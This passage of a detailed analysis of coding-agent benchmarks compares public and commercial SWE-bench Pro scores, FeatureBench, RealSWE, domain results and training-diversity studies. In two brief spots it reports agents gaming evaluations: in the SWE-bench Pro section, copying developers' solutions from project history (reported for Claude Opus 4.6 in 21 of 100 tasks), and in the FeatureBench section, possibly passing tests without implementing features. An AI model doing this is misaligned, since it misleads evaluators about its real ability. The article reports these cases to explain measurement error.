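| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 points |
| *2026 results* | | | |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 points |
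| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 points |

The 2025 public scores come from runs with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. Scale Labs later allowed 250 turns with no cost limit, and Claude Sonnet 4's public score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. Morph compares that 42.7% with the older commercial score of 9.1%, which suggests a fall of 34 points, but most of that difference probably comes from the larger budget in the later public run. The four 2026 models used the same scaffold on the public and commercial sets, so their scores should be more comparable.

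Those four models scored 10 points lower on average on the commercial set. Their results aren't independent, because all four attempted tasks from the same 29 repositories. If resolve rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 10 points, each model's gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 10-point gap is borderline statistically significant.

The real variation between repositories may be larger. In the 2025 runs, Deng and colleagues found some public repositories where every model resolved less than 10% of tasks, and others where some models resolved more than 50%. If 11 repositories were equally difficult and had about 66 tasks each, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest resolve rates. Programming language probably explains part of the variation, since models generally did better in Go and Python than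 in JavaScript and TypeScript. The strongest models were more consistent across repositories than the weaker ones.

Familiarity could explain the lower commercial scores, but so could poorer documentation or harder tasks in the startup code. Task quality may also differ. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that 30% of the public tasks are broken. In the audit behind that estimate, an automated review checked by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The audit did not cover the commercial tasks. According to Morph, Scale has since released a second version of the public set with 642 validated tasks.

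Morph also describes a flaw that let agents find the developers' solution in the project's history. One user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Scale hasn't said whether its leaderboard runs were affected. If agents could do this more often in the public tasks, part of the gap would come from copied answers.

The ranking changes between the two sets, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. GPT-5.4 is 7.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on public code and 3.7 points behind it on commercial code. That 10.9-point reversal barely exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points, and it is the largest among the six pairs of models.

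The commercial scores themselves are more informative than the gap between them and the public scores. Muse Spark 1.1 resolved about half of the commercial tasks, a rate equal to 84% of its public score, in codebases it almost certainly hadn't seen. Familiarity with those codebases can't explain that success, although the model may have learned the frameworks and libraries they use. Newer models have higher public scores, including a company-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but no commercial scores.

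### Larger work in familiar projects

FeatureBench, in which agents rebuild deleted features, keeps some of SWE-bench's repositories but changes the work. Zhou and colleagues automated most of the process of creating a task:

1. The system runs the tests for one feature, along with other tests from the project, and records which functions call which others.
2. A language model identifies the functions that the feature's tests are meant to check.
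3. Starting from those functions, the system follows the calls and deletes code that belongs to the feature. It keeps any function that the other tests also use.
4. It checks that the feature's tests now fail and the other tests still pass, and that everything passes again when the deleted code is restored.

The agent receives a description of the feature and the exact names, inputs and outputs of the functions it must provide. In most tasks it can also see the rest of the project, but in the others it has to build the feature without any existing code.

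To compare their benchmark with SWE-bench, Zhou and colleagues selected the tasks from the eight repositories that both benchmarks use. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2% of these tasks, compared with 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder resolved none, although they scored between 55% and 74% on Verified. These models are about a year old and newer ones would probably do better, but a gap this large shows that knowing a repository is far from enough to succeed at every kind of work in it.

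The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building features instead of fixing bugs, because the tasks are also much larger:

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench (tasks with existing code) |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the description | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the developers' solution | 33 | 790 |
| Files in the solution | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Tests that must change from failing to passing | 9 | 63 |

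An agent must pass every test to resolve a task, so more tests can lower its resolve rate even if the quality of its code stays the same. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of passing each test, it would pass all nine tests in an average SWE-bench task 76% of the time, but all 63 in an average FeatureBench task only 15% of the time. The actual effect is smaller because real tests are not independent, and one mistake can cause many to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 passed an average of 41% of the feature tests in the shared repositories, so many of its solutions partly worked.

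Scores also depend heavily on the information agents have. When Zhou and colleagues let agents see the tests for 30 FeatureBench tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's resolve rate rose from 10% to 60% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20% to 63%, although the repositories and features were the same. The tests told the agents what the code had to do and let them check their work, so the low original scores do not mean that the agents were incapable of writing that much code. Some agents may also have written code that passed the tests without implementing the feature properly, which the resolve rate can't detect.

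Familiarity with a repository didn't give the models an obvious advantage within FeatureBench either. With the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 10.5% of all 200 tasks, twice its rate in the repositories shared with SWE-bench. The other three models resolved between 3.5% and 5.5% of the full set and none of the shared subset. The difference could come from feature difficulty, since features from SymPy and Sphinx require about 1,000 lines on average and those from the machine-learning library Transformers about 500.

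### The same task with less information

*RealSWE*, by Kim, Gwon and colleagues, comes closest to changing only one thing. It keeps the repository, the required fix and the tests, and changes only the request. The researchers started with 718 requests that developers had made to coding agents, of which 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a little extra context such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro did the same. The developers' requests were also much more casual than the benchmark tasks.

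The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match these habits and tested seven models, with three runs of each version. Resolve rates fell for every model, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and 6.4 on average. They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

In further tests on four of the models, neither casual wording alone nor removing the steps to reproduce a bug had a consistent effect. Removing the description of the correct behaviour lowered the resolve rate for bug fixes by 8 points. Removing the reason for a feature request lowered the rate for features by 3.4 points on average. A feature request already describes what the software should do, which may be why shortening it lowers the rate less.

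Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because when the request no longer describes how the software should behave, an agent can make a reasonable choice that fails the hidden tests. The experiment may also overstate the loss for a typical benchmark task, because the researchers used only tasks whose original descriptions contained every kind of information they wanted to remove. They didn't test any models from the top of the leaderboards, and a stronger model might infer more from the code.

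The ranking changed only slightly. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, while the first, sixth and seventh places stayed the same. *RealSWE* reports a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but its table of scores implies only 1.5 points. These results are weak evidence that realistic requests would change which model a user should choose.

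A similar experiment on SWE-bench Pro had a larger effect. People had added detailed requirements to the public tasks, along with the names of any functions the tests expected. When Deng and colleagues removed this information, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when an agent has to guess the expected names or behaviour.

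### Does the task matter more than the repository?

The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points and as a change in log-odds, the scale used in the earlier formula for success. Percentage points alone can mislead, because a fall from 15% to 5% is a much larger proportional loss than a fall from 60% to 50%.

| Comparison | Resolve rate | Change in points | Change in log-odds | What else differs |
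|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different repositories** | | | | |
| SWE-bench-Live: shared to other repositories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.0% to 18.9% | −4.1 | −0.25 | Project size, and possibly fix size |
| SWE-bench to less popular packages, GPT-4o | 16.6% to 15.1% | −1.5 | −0.11 | Larger fixes, much smaller projects |
| SWE-bench to applications, GPT-4o | 16.6% to 10.2% | −6.4 | −0.56 | Larger fixes, age of issues |
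| SWE-bench Pro: public to commercial, average of four 2026 models | 56.9% to 46.7% | −10.2 | −0.41 | Kind of software, and possibly task quality |
| **Different work or information** | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified to FeatureBench's shared repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% to 5.2% | −69.2 | −3.97 | Task type, size, number of tests and mix of projects all change together |
| RealSWE: original to realistic requests, average of seven models | 46.8% to 40.4% | −6.4 | −0.26 | The tests may check behaviour that the request omits |
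| SWE-bench Pro without added requirements, GPT-5 | 25.9% to 8.4% | −17.5 | −1.34 | The tests may reject valid solutions |
| FeatureBench with visible tests, GPT-5.1-Codex | 20.0% to 63.3% | +43.3 | +1.93 | The agent can also check its work |

Changing the work or the information can clearly have a larger effect than moving to another group of repositories. But the largest figure, from FeatureBench, is weak evidence about the effect of task type itself. In SWE-bench-Live, the difference between the smallest fixes and those of more than 100 lines is at least 2.1 in log-odds, more than half of the FeatureBench gap. Those tasks all come from ordinary GitHub issues, so size seems to matter a great deal even when the task isn't to build a whole feature.

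On the original requests in *RealSWE*, the seven models resolved an average of 53% of bug fixes and 40% of feature requests, a difference of 0.5 in log-odds. This difference probably overstates the effect of task type, because Verified contains few feature requests, so most of those in *RealSWE* must come from SWE-bench Pro, where the changes are larger. The effect of type alone may therefore be no greater than the effect of moving from public to private code. The size of the change and the information available to the agent seem to matter more than either.

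The repository comparisons average over groups, which can hide large differences between individual projects. In SWE-bench Pro, the gap between a repository where every model scores below 10% and one where some score above 50% is more than 2.2 in log-odds. But a project that is hard for every model affects the difficulty term in the formula, and need not show that any model lacks familiarity or domain skill. Evidence of differences in familiarity or domain skill would come from models that do unusually well or badly on particular projects compared with other models.

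A better comparison would match tasks on the size of the fix, the detail in the request and the strictness of the tests, and then vary the repository and task type separately. Researchers could do part of this with existing data, for example by comparing single-file fixes of similar length in the two groups of SWE-bench-Live repositories. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) instead estimates the effects of many properties of the fix, the repository and the issue description together, using 51,000 tasks. With enough tasks in each repository, such an analysis could separate a project's general difficulty from the size of the changes its developers made.

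## Results by application domain

Scores by domain can show whether some domains are harder than others and whether agents rank differently across them, as when the best agent for data libraries is not the best for databases. As with single repositories, only a difference in ranking suggests that agents have separate skills, since a low score for every agent may just mean that the tasks are harder.

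Most of the available figures are relevant to the first question. They either cover a single model or include so few tasks in each domain that a change in the models' ranking could easily be due to chance.

### Seven domains and the effect of size

The largest set of domain scores comes from Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*. Their benchmark, LEGO-REPO, has 522 Python packages, each from a different GitHub project with at least 1,000 stars. For each task, they remove the package's code and ask a model to rebuild it from the public interface. The model gets feedback from the project's own tests and has up to five attempts at each module (roughly one file of code). Scores on those tests are scaled so that an empty package gets 0 and the original code gets 100.

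The table gives the scores of GPT-5.6-terra, the best of the 13 models in the study. The last column, calculated from the study's five difficulty bands, shows what each domain would score if each of its packages scored the average for its band. The bands depend on the number of modules and the number of tests that the original code passes.

| Domain | Packages | Average modules | Score | Score expected from difficulty band |
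|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 158 | 61 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Databases and storage | 149 | 37 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Compilers and languages | 131 | 32 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Graphics and vision | 32 | 44 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Scientific computing | 26 | 51 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Quantitative finance | 14 | 33 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| Cryptography and security | 12 | 36 | 38.8 | 37.6 |

Scores differ by up to 14 points between domains, and the gap between machine learning and compilers is larger than chance would usually produce. The difficulty bands account for almost all of the variation, and no domain is more than 1.3 points from the score expected for its mix of bands. Machine learning, which has the lowest score, also has the largest packages.

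The match looks better than it is, partly because machine learning supplies 44 of the 82 packages in the hardest band, so its own results largely determine that band's average. Chance could also move a score based on 12 or 14 packages by several points, so the close match in the smallest domains must be partly luck. Still, these results give no sign that database packages are harder than other packages of the same size. Jin and colleagues describe domain and difficulty as confounded and base their claims about scale on the bands instead of the domains.

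The domain scores cover only one model, so they cannot show whether the ranking of models changes between domains. The scores by difficulty band cover all 13 models. GPT-5.6-terra is first in every band, and the next four models keep the same order except in the hardest band, where fourth and fifth place swap. Larger packages therefore lower every model's score without putting a different model first. If the domains differ mainly in package size, the ranking would probably be similar across domains too, although the band averages could hide a model that is unusually good at one kind of software.

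Changing the scaffold did not reverse any result either. When GPT-5.6-terra had access to a library of 1,424 reusable components, its score rose by 16 to 25 points in all seven domains.

### What a database task tests

A database engine has to do more than return the right rows. It groups changes into transactions, which must take effect completely or not at all, even if the machine crashes halfway through or another user is changing the same rows. It also has a query planner, which decides how to find the rows, for example by reading the whole table or using an index. A bad plan still produces the right answer, but slowly. A locking mistake may appear only when two users act at almost the same moment.

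The database categories in benchmarks include much software other than database engines. LEGO-REPO has 149 packages under databases and storage, but its finer set of labels puts only 24 of all 522 packages under data storage. Every package is in Python, whereas engines are often in C or C++, so most of the 149 are probably libraries that convert, send or query data. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program by observing how it behaves, has seven programs in its database category. Yang and colleagues name three of them as examples, and none is an engine, since atlas and skeema manage database schemas and dsq runs queries on data files.

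SQLite and DuckDB are also in ProgramBench, and one of the published tests for DuckDB shows what an agent has to reproduce. The test first writes a small file of comma-separated values:

| id | name | value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 100 |
| 2 | Bob | 200 |

It then tells the program to import the file as a table called `my_data` and to run this query:

`SELECT name FROM my_data WHERE value > 150;`

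The test passes if the program exits without an error and its output contains "Bob" but not "Alice". An agent's program therefore has to parse the import command, split the file into columns, store the column names, evaluate a simple condition and print the result. It can do this by reading the rows one at a time, with no transactions, indexes or query planner.

A program that compares the values as text still gives the right answer by accident, because "200" comes after "150" in alphabetical order and "100" comes before it. A third row with the value 90 would expose the mistake, because "90" comes after "150" as text and the program would wrongly include it.

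This is only one test, and the median program in ProgramBench has 770, so others may well catch the error. But the tests check only a program's output, exit code and files, not its speed, so the quality of a query planner has almost no effect on the score. An agent could score well on a database engine and still lack much of what database engineers know.

### Language, size and test quality

Language is hard to separate from domain in ProgramBench. Across nine models, agents passed an average of 38.5% of the tests for programs originally written in Rust, 38.4% for Go and 27.7% for C or C++. The C and C++ group includes DuckDB and the video tool FFmpeg. Yang and colleagues think the complexity of such programs probably explains the lower scores.

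Their experiment supports this explanation. The agents could write their versions in any language and chose the original program's language in only half of the runs, so the difficulty of writing C cannot be the whole reason for the gap. Size clearly matters, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed 74% of the tests for the 28 easiest programs and 25% for the 29 hardest, and the difficulty rating depends only on lines of code and the number of other packages a program needs.

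The models ranked in much the same order in all three language groups. When the researchers grouped programs by difficulty, the top model changed only in the hard group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third on the easy and medium programs but narrowly led on the 29 hard ones, with 28.6% against 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Requiring a different language from the original had a clearer effect on the models' ranking. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, while all three GPT models gained 4.2 points. The models may have separate skills in each language, or some may choose a language that does not suit them when given the choice. Either way, if a suite changes language and domain together, people interpreting its results could mistake an effect of language for a domain skill.

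The strictness of the tests also varies between programs. The researchers' generated tests run 86% of the code in Miller, a tool for processing tables of data, but only 47% in FFmpeg and 13% in the documentation generator Doxygen, so an agent can leave out much of what Doxygen does without failing a test. Slow software is at a disadvantage in LEGO-REPO, which stops a test suite after 15 minutes and gives no credit for unfinished runs. In its basic configuration, 35 of the 214 packages that scored zero failed because of problems with the environment or installing dependencies.

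### Build tools and testing frameworks

A build tool represents a project as a graph of dependencies, in which the finished program depends on compiled files and those depend on source files. The tool works through the graph in order and, to save time, rebuilds only the parts whose inputs have changed. If a dependency is missing from the graph, a programmer can edit a file and get a successful build that still contains the old code. A test that builds everything from scratch will not find this mistake, because it never uses results saved from an earlier build.

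Testing frameworks pose a different problem because they often test themselves. FeatureBench uses pytest to score every project, including pytest itself. A mistake in the code that finds or runs tests could therefore make many tests fail at once, even if the feature itself works.

Zhou and colleagues report FeatureBench results by repository for seven combinations of model and scaffold. The table includes only the build tools, the testing framework and the main data libraries, plus MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, for comparison. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages and reproduce each combination's total score.

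| Repository | Kind of software | Tasks | Average lines to write | Feature tests passed (lowest to highest) | Tasks resolved (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meson | Build tool | A few | 220 | 24–29% | 0 |
| setuptools | Build and packaging tool | A few | 3,283 | 0–23% | 0 |
| Hatch | Build and packaging tool | A few | 847 | 4–18% | 0 |
| pytest | Testing framework | A few | 528 | 12–68% | 0 |
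| pandas | Data library | 20 | 1,523 | 18–50% | 0–2 |
| xarray | Data library | A few | 848 | 21–50% | 0 |
| scikit-learn | Machine-learning library | 3 | 901 | 50–98% | 0–2 |
| astropy | Astronomy library | 17 | 800 | 6–35% | 0–2 |
| MLflow | Experiment tracking | 49 | 733 | 32–54% | 4–14 |

No agent resolved any tasks from the three build tools or from pytest. But these four repositories and seven others have at most 22 tasks in total, or about two each. An agent that resolves 10% of tasks in every domain would fail all six or so build-tool tasks more than half the time, so the zeros are not evidence that build tools are especially hard.

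Some of the shares of tests passed may reflect no real progress, although they look more informative. FeatureBench accepts tasks in which some feature tests already pass before the agent starts, up to 30% in the example configuration. Six of the seven combinations passed exactly 3.8% of Hatch's tests, and six passed exactly 25% of those for the type checker mypy. Very different agents probably got identical results because those tests pass whatever the agent does. The narrow range for Meson could have the same cause.

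LEGO-REPO corrects for this by first running the tests on an empty package. In 87 of its 522 packages, at least one test passes before any code is written. The most extreme case is pandera, a library that checks tables of data, where 1,577 tests pass with no code and 1,807 pass with the original code. An agent that wrote nothing would therefore have a raw pass rate of 87% on pandera.

The other suites add little about these two domains. LEGO-REPO has 20 packages for packaging and development environments and 14 for testing, but its seven domains group them with other software. ProgramBench has 24 programs under "Build & Codegen". The examples include grex, which writes search patterns from sample text, and gotests, which generates tests for Go programs, so perhaps few of the 24 are build tools like Meson.

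### Data and scientific libraries

Data libraries have to deal with rounding errors because computers store most decimal fractions as approximations. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives a number slightly different from 0.3. Two correct methods can also differ in the last few digits if they add the same numbers in a different order. Tests therefore usually accept any answer within a small tolerance. They can miss a real error if the tolerance is too wide, or reject a good solution if it is too narrow.

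Many of these libraries also have a compiled part, written in a faster language such as C. A change to that part takes effect only after the programmer recompiles the library, and an error there can crash Python instead of producing a readable message.

Scores for data libraries mainly measure their Python code, because the benchmarks mostly leave out the compiled part. FeatureBench selects code to delete by tracing calls between Python functions, which does not reach inside compiled code. LEGO-REPO requires only the Python code and lets a solution use copies of the original compiled files. For MarkupSafe, a small text-processing package, 41 of 79 tests run only when the compiled part is present.

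In FeatureBench, scores vary as much among data libraries as between domains. With the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 98% of the feature tests for scikit-learn, 50% for pandas and 20% for astropy. A single score for data libraries would therefore depend mostly on how many tasks came from each library. Task size does not fully explain the differences. Pandas features need about 70% more code than scikit-learn features, but astropy features need slightly less code than scikit-learn features and had much lower scores.

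FeatureBench's overall score also depends heavily on one repository. MLflow supplies about a quarter of the tasks but accounts for 14 of the 25 that GPT-5.1-Codex resolved. The benchmark draws on 24 repositories, but its tasks are spread so unevenly that the effective number is about 8.

### Do agents change places?

FeatureBench is the best of these sources for this question, because four of its seven model-scaffold combinations run different models on the same scaffold, OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the largest share of feature tests overall and was first or tied for first in 22 of the 24 repositories. The two exceptions were pytest, where Gemini 3 Pro passed 68% and Claude 60%, and setuptools, where Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2 each passed 23% and Claude 20%.

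The two exceptions, a testing framework and a build tool, have only a few tasks each, and results from so few tasks are too unstable to establish a pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92% of the tests for the machine-learning library Accelerate in one scaffold and none in another. For Optuna, a library that tunes machine-learning models, the figures were 93% and 14%. If the same model's score can differ by 79 points or more, a gap of 3 or 8 points between two models does not show a difference in skill.

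The ranking of the other three models varied across the larger repositories. Qwen3-Coder was ahead of the other two on MLflow, DeepSeek on the language-model library Transformers, and Gemini on pandas. Their overall shares of tests passed were only six points apart, so small differences could change their order. One clearly stronger model led on almost every kind of software, which is consistent with general coding ability, although stable rankings are weak evidence for it.

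GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest overall resolve rate in FeatureBench but passed only 31% of the tests for Liger-Kernel, a library of fast routines for training language models on graphics processors. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude passed between 63% and 77%. The gap could reflect a weakness in programming graphics processors, which is a specialised skill. It could also come from the scaffold, since only GPT-5.1-Codex ran in Codex, or from chance, since the library has just seven tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved one of them and Claude resolved four. Even if Claude's four included that one, the models would differ on only three tasks, and all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time if the two were equally able.

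### Suites that stay within science

Three benchmarks draw only on scientific software, where a programmer may need to understand the subject as well as the code. *SWE-bench Science*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), has 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields. One task involves projecting a map of brain regions onto a surface. The software labels each region with a number, and the faulty method averages the numbers of neighbouring points. Halfway between regions 10 and 20, this gives 15, which may be a different part of the brain. The correct method takes the most common label. A programmer who mistakes the labels for measurements will not see anything wrong with averaging them.

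Some tasks in the benchmark don't depend on science in this way. In one biology task, a program stops counting entries in a database too early because it has reached the end of another file. Someone could fix this bug with little knowledge of genetics.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, resolved 47.9% of the tasks, about half its score on SWE-bench Verified. Much of that difference may come from the way the tasks were built rather than from the science in them. The reference solutions add 118 lines and delete 45 on average, and the designers hid the causes of the problems. They also wrote private tests that vary the units, scales or boundary conditions. Claude averaged 97% on the visible tests but passed all the private tests in fewer than half of the tasks.

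Xu and colleagues caution that each field has too few tasks for reliable comparisons. Even in chemistry, the largest field with 24 tasks, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 10 points. Six fields have one task each.

The results compare agents by type of task. Claude Opus 5 led on repairs of known defects and on tasks where the agent had to discover the cause of a scientific discrepancy. On the 18 tasks that required connecting several parts of a system, Claude Opus 5 resolved five (28%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved eight (44%), a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it relates to the type of task and not the application domain.

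*AInsteinBench* (2025) has 244 tasks from just six projects, each in its own field, such as PySCF for quantum chemistry and OpenMM for simulating molecules. Using so few projects gives more tasks per field, but a field's effect on scores cannot be separated from that of its one project. The type of task also differs between projects. The Einstein Toolkit, which simulates gravity around objects such as black holes, has tasks in which the agent rebuilds a deleted component, while most tasks from past changes to the projects are bug fixes. A low score for the toolkit could therefore reflect the physics, the codebase or the type of task.

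*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. Its DomainFix section has 72 issues from 12 scientific and engineering projects in 11 research fields. Three experts had to agree that each issue required knowledge of the subject. Its CrossRepo section has 200 issues from 67 repositories, where useful information is in a different project. The fixes are similar in size, averaging 158 lines in DomainFix and 191 in CrossRepo. All five models below used the OpenHands scaffold.

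| Model | CrossRepo | DomainFix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.0% | 38.9% | −5.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 44.7% | 33.3% | −11.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.5% | 38.9% | −2.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.5% | 31.9% | −9.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.0% | 27.8% | −15.2 points |

Every model did worse on DomainFix, by 8.8 points on average. This suggests that specialist issues are harder even when the fixes are no larger, but the five results are not independent because all the models attempted the same issues from the same 12 projects. If resolve rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier examples, each model's difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

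The models' order also changes. GPT-5.4 leads Qwen3.5-Plus by 1.5 points on CrossRepo but trails it by 11.1 points on DomainFix. Separate domain skills would produce this kind of reversal. The 12.6-point change in the gap has a standard error of about 9 points if the two models' results are treated as independent. The true error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same issues. However, this is the largest reversal among ten possible pairs, and selecting the largest makes a chance result more likely. The reversal is a reason to collect more tasks, but it is not yet evidence of a separate skill.

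### How often missing knowledge causes failure

If agents have separate domain skills, some of their failures should come from not knowing the subject. Xu and colleagues examined the failed attempts of eight agents and assigned each to one main cause:

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair, or parts that do not work together | 211 | 33% |
| Wrong or missing scientific knowledge or abstraction | 177 | 28% |
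| Correct idea that does not extend to other cases | 153 | 24% |
| Fix for a symptom and not the cause | 98 | 15% |

The share of failures caused by missing knowledge ranged from 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 41% for Claude Opus 5. Claude had the fewest failures overall, and its share is high partly because it rarely failed for some of the other reasons, such as fixing a symptom instead of the cause, which it did only twice.

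These shares depend on how the researchers drew the categories. An agent that applies a principle to one case but not another may also lack a proper understanding of it, and counting both categories would raise the share to 52%. But a "wrong abstraction" can be an ordinary programming mistake in a scientific program. In FeatureBench, which covers a wider range of software, the most common error in Claude Opus 4.5's failed solutions was using an undefined name. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty keeping track of several files, which has little to do with any particular domain.

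Giving agents the missing knowledge is a more direct test than classifying their mistakes. For 91 of the tasks in SWE-bench Science, the researchers could remove explanations of the science while leaving the code, the visible tests and the description of the problem in place. They ran two agents with and without this help:

| Model | Resolved without the information | Resolved with it | Solved only without it | Solved only with it |
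|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 91 | 29 of 91 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 15 of 91 | 21 of 91 | 3 | 9 |

DeepSeek, the weaker model, improved and GPT-5.6-sol did slightly worse, but neither change is clearly larger than chance. If the information made no difference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time for DeepSeek and 50% for GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers' reading of individual cases suggests that an explanation sometimes supplied a constraint the code did not reveal, and sometimes led the agent to settle on the wrong cause too early. GPT-5.6-sol may already know most of the science and fail mainly when applying it.

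Encouraging web search helped much more on DomainFix than on two other sets of tasks. GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold resolved 30 of the 72 DomainFix issues with its default instructions and 44 with instructions that encouraged it to search while coding, a gain of 19 percentage points. The same instructions added 9 points on CrossRepo and 4 on tasks that involved adapting a project to a new version of a package it uses.

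This is the best evidence in these studies that specialist tasks demand knowledge that an agent lacks. It also suggests that an agent can often fill the gap by searching. If so, a low score in a domain may reflect the agent's access to information as much as its skill. However, the agent may have solved some of the 14 extra issues by finding an existing solution rather than by learning the relevant science. Chen, Meng and colleagues designed their search tools to block the target project's own pages, but other sites can hold copies of its code or discussions of the same bug.

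## Training on some repositories and testing on others

Models on a leaderboard differ in many ways, and their developers rarely publish which repositories they used for training. If one model does better than another on data libraries, it may have been trained on more of them, or it may be a stronger model overall. Researchers can separate these possibilities by training copies of the same model on different repositories and giving every copy the same test. If everything else is equal, the choice of repositories caused the difference in scores.

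Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, a short final stage of training for a base model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and code. A stronger model first attempts many tasks. The records of its attempts are called trajectories, and the researchers usually keep only the successful ones. The smaller base model then learns to imitate them.

To test the effect of repository diversity, researchers have to keep the amount of data fixed. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) concluded that repository diversity was "not yet a bottleneck", but it added repositories in alphabetical order, each with all of its trajectories, so the amount of data grew with the number of repositories. It also had only 11 repositories to add.

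### How SWE-smith makes its tasks

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the usual way of making tasks. Instead of starting from past fixes, they install one version of a project and then break it in hundreds of ways:

- A language model rewrites a function, either with instructions to add a bug or from only the function's header and description.
- A program makes mechanical changes, such as reversing a condition or deleting a loop.
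- A language model undoes the changes from a past pull request.
- The system combines several of these bugs into one harder task.

The system keeps a bug only if it makes at least one passing test fail, and a language model then writes an issue describing it. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 popular Python projects for about $1,360. The researchers excluded all 12 SWE-bench repositories so they could test on SWE-bench.

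They then trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an open model, on 5,016 successful trajectories, most of them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%. Training on other projects can therefore greatly improve a model's score on these 12, but this result alone doesn't show whether the variety of projects mattered.

### More repositories, same amount of data

Yang and colleagues trained four copies of the smaller 7B model on 700 trajectories each, drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. All the tasks were mechanical bugs. For each copy, Claude attempted 1,000 tasks and solved between 707 and 723, so the four sets were about equally difficult.

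Scores on Verified rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 4 repositories to 25 would raise scores about a third more than going from 25 to 100, even though it adds only 21 repositories instead of 75.

The gains are small in absolute terms because these models solved few tasks. In a related experiment, the 7B model resolved 8.6% of Verified, give or take 1.8 points, after training on about 500 trajectories with mechanical bugs. Differences between neighbouring points on the curve could therefore be noise. But three studies from 2026 also kept the number of trajectories fixed and found an effect in the same direction.

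*Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an exercise in which the agent reads a description of a function, finds the function in the project and writes a comment there. *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent damage a working software environment, for example by corrupting a system library, and trained models to repair it. *POSEIDON* (2026) used scientific repositories and has the best controls, since it also kept the average difficulty and the mix of task types the same.

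| Study | Trajectories | Repositories compared | Test | Effect of more repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 700 | 4, 25, 50 and 100 | SWE-bench Verified | Roughly logarithmic gain |
| Xie and colleagues | 500 | 7 and 500 | 50 easier SWE-bench tasks | Higher score with 500 |
| Lin and colleagues | 100 | Different numbers from a pool of 29 | Terminal-Bench | Gain at every step |
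| *POSEIDON* | Fixed total | Increasing numbers of scientific projects | Four scientific benchmarks | Consistent gain |

These experiments support variety in training, but they don't show what kind of variety helps. A set of 700 trajectories has about 175 per repository if it draws on four repositories, but only seven if it draws on 100. The models trained on more repositories may have done better because they saw less repetition, regardless of what the software was for. Comparing training on 100 web projects with training on 100 projects from many domains would separate the effect of less repetition from that of domain variety, but none of the four studies did this.

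Much larger collections now exist. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gathered 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories for training, and *SWE-rebench V2* extended the method to other languages. Neither study compared agents trained on more varied subsets with agents trained on less varied ones, and *SWE-rebench V2* lists the lack of training experiments on different subsets as a limitation. *daVinci-Env* (2026) offers about 45,300 tasks from 12,800 repositories. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) covers 17 domains and argues that this breadth helps agents generalise across projects. The claim is plausible but needs to be tested with the same kind of controlled comparison.

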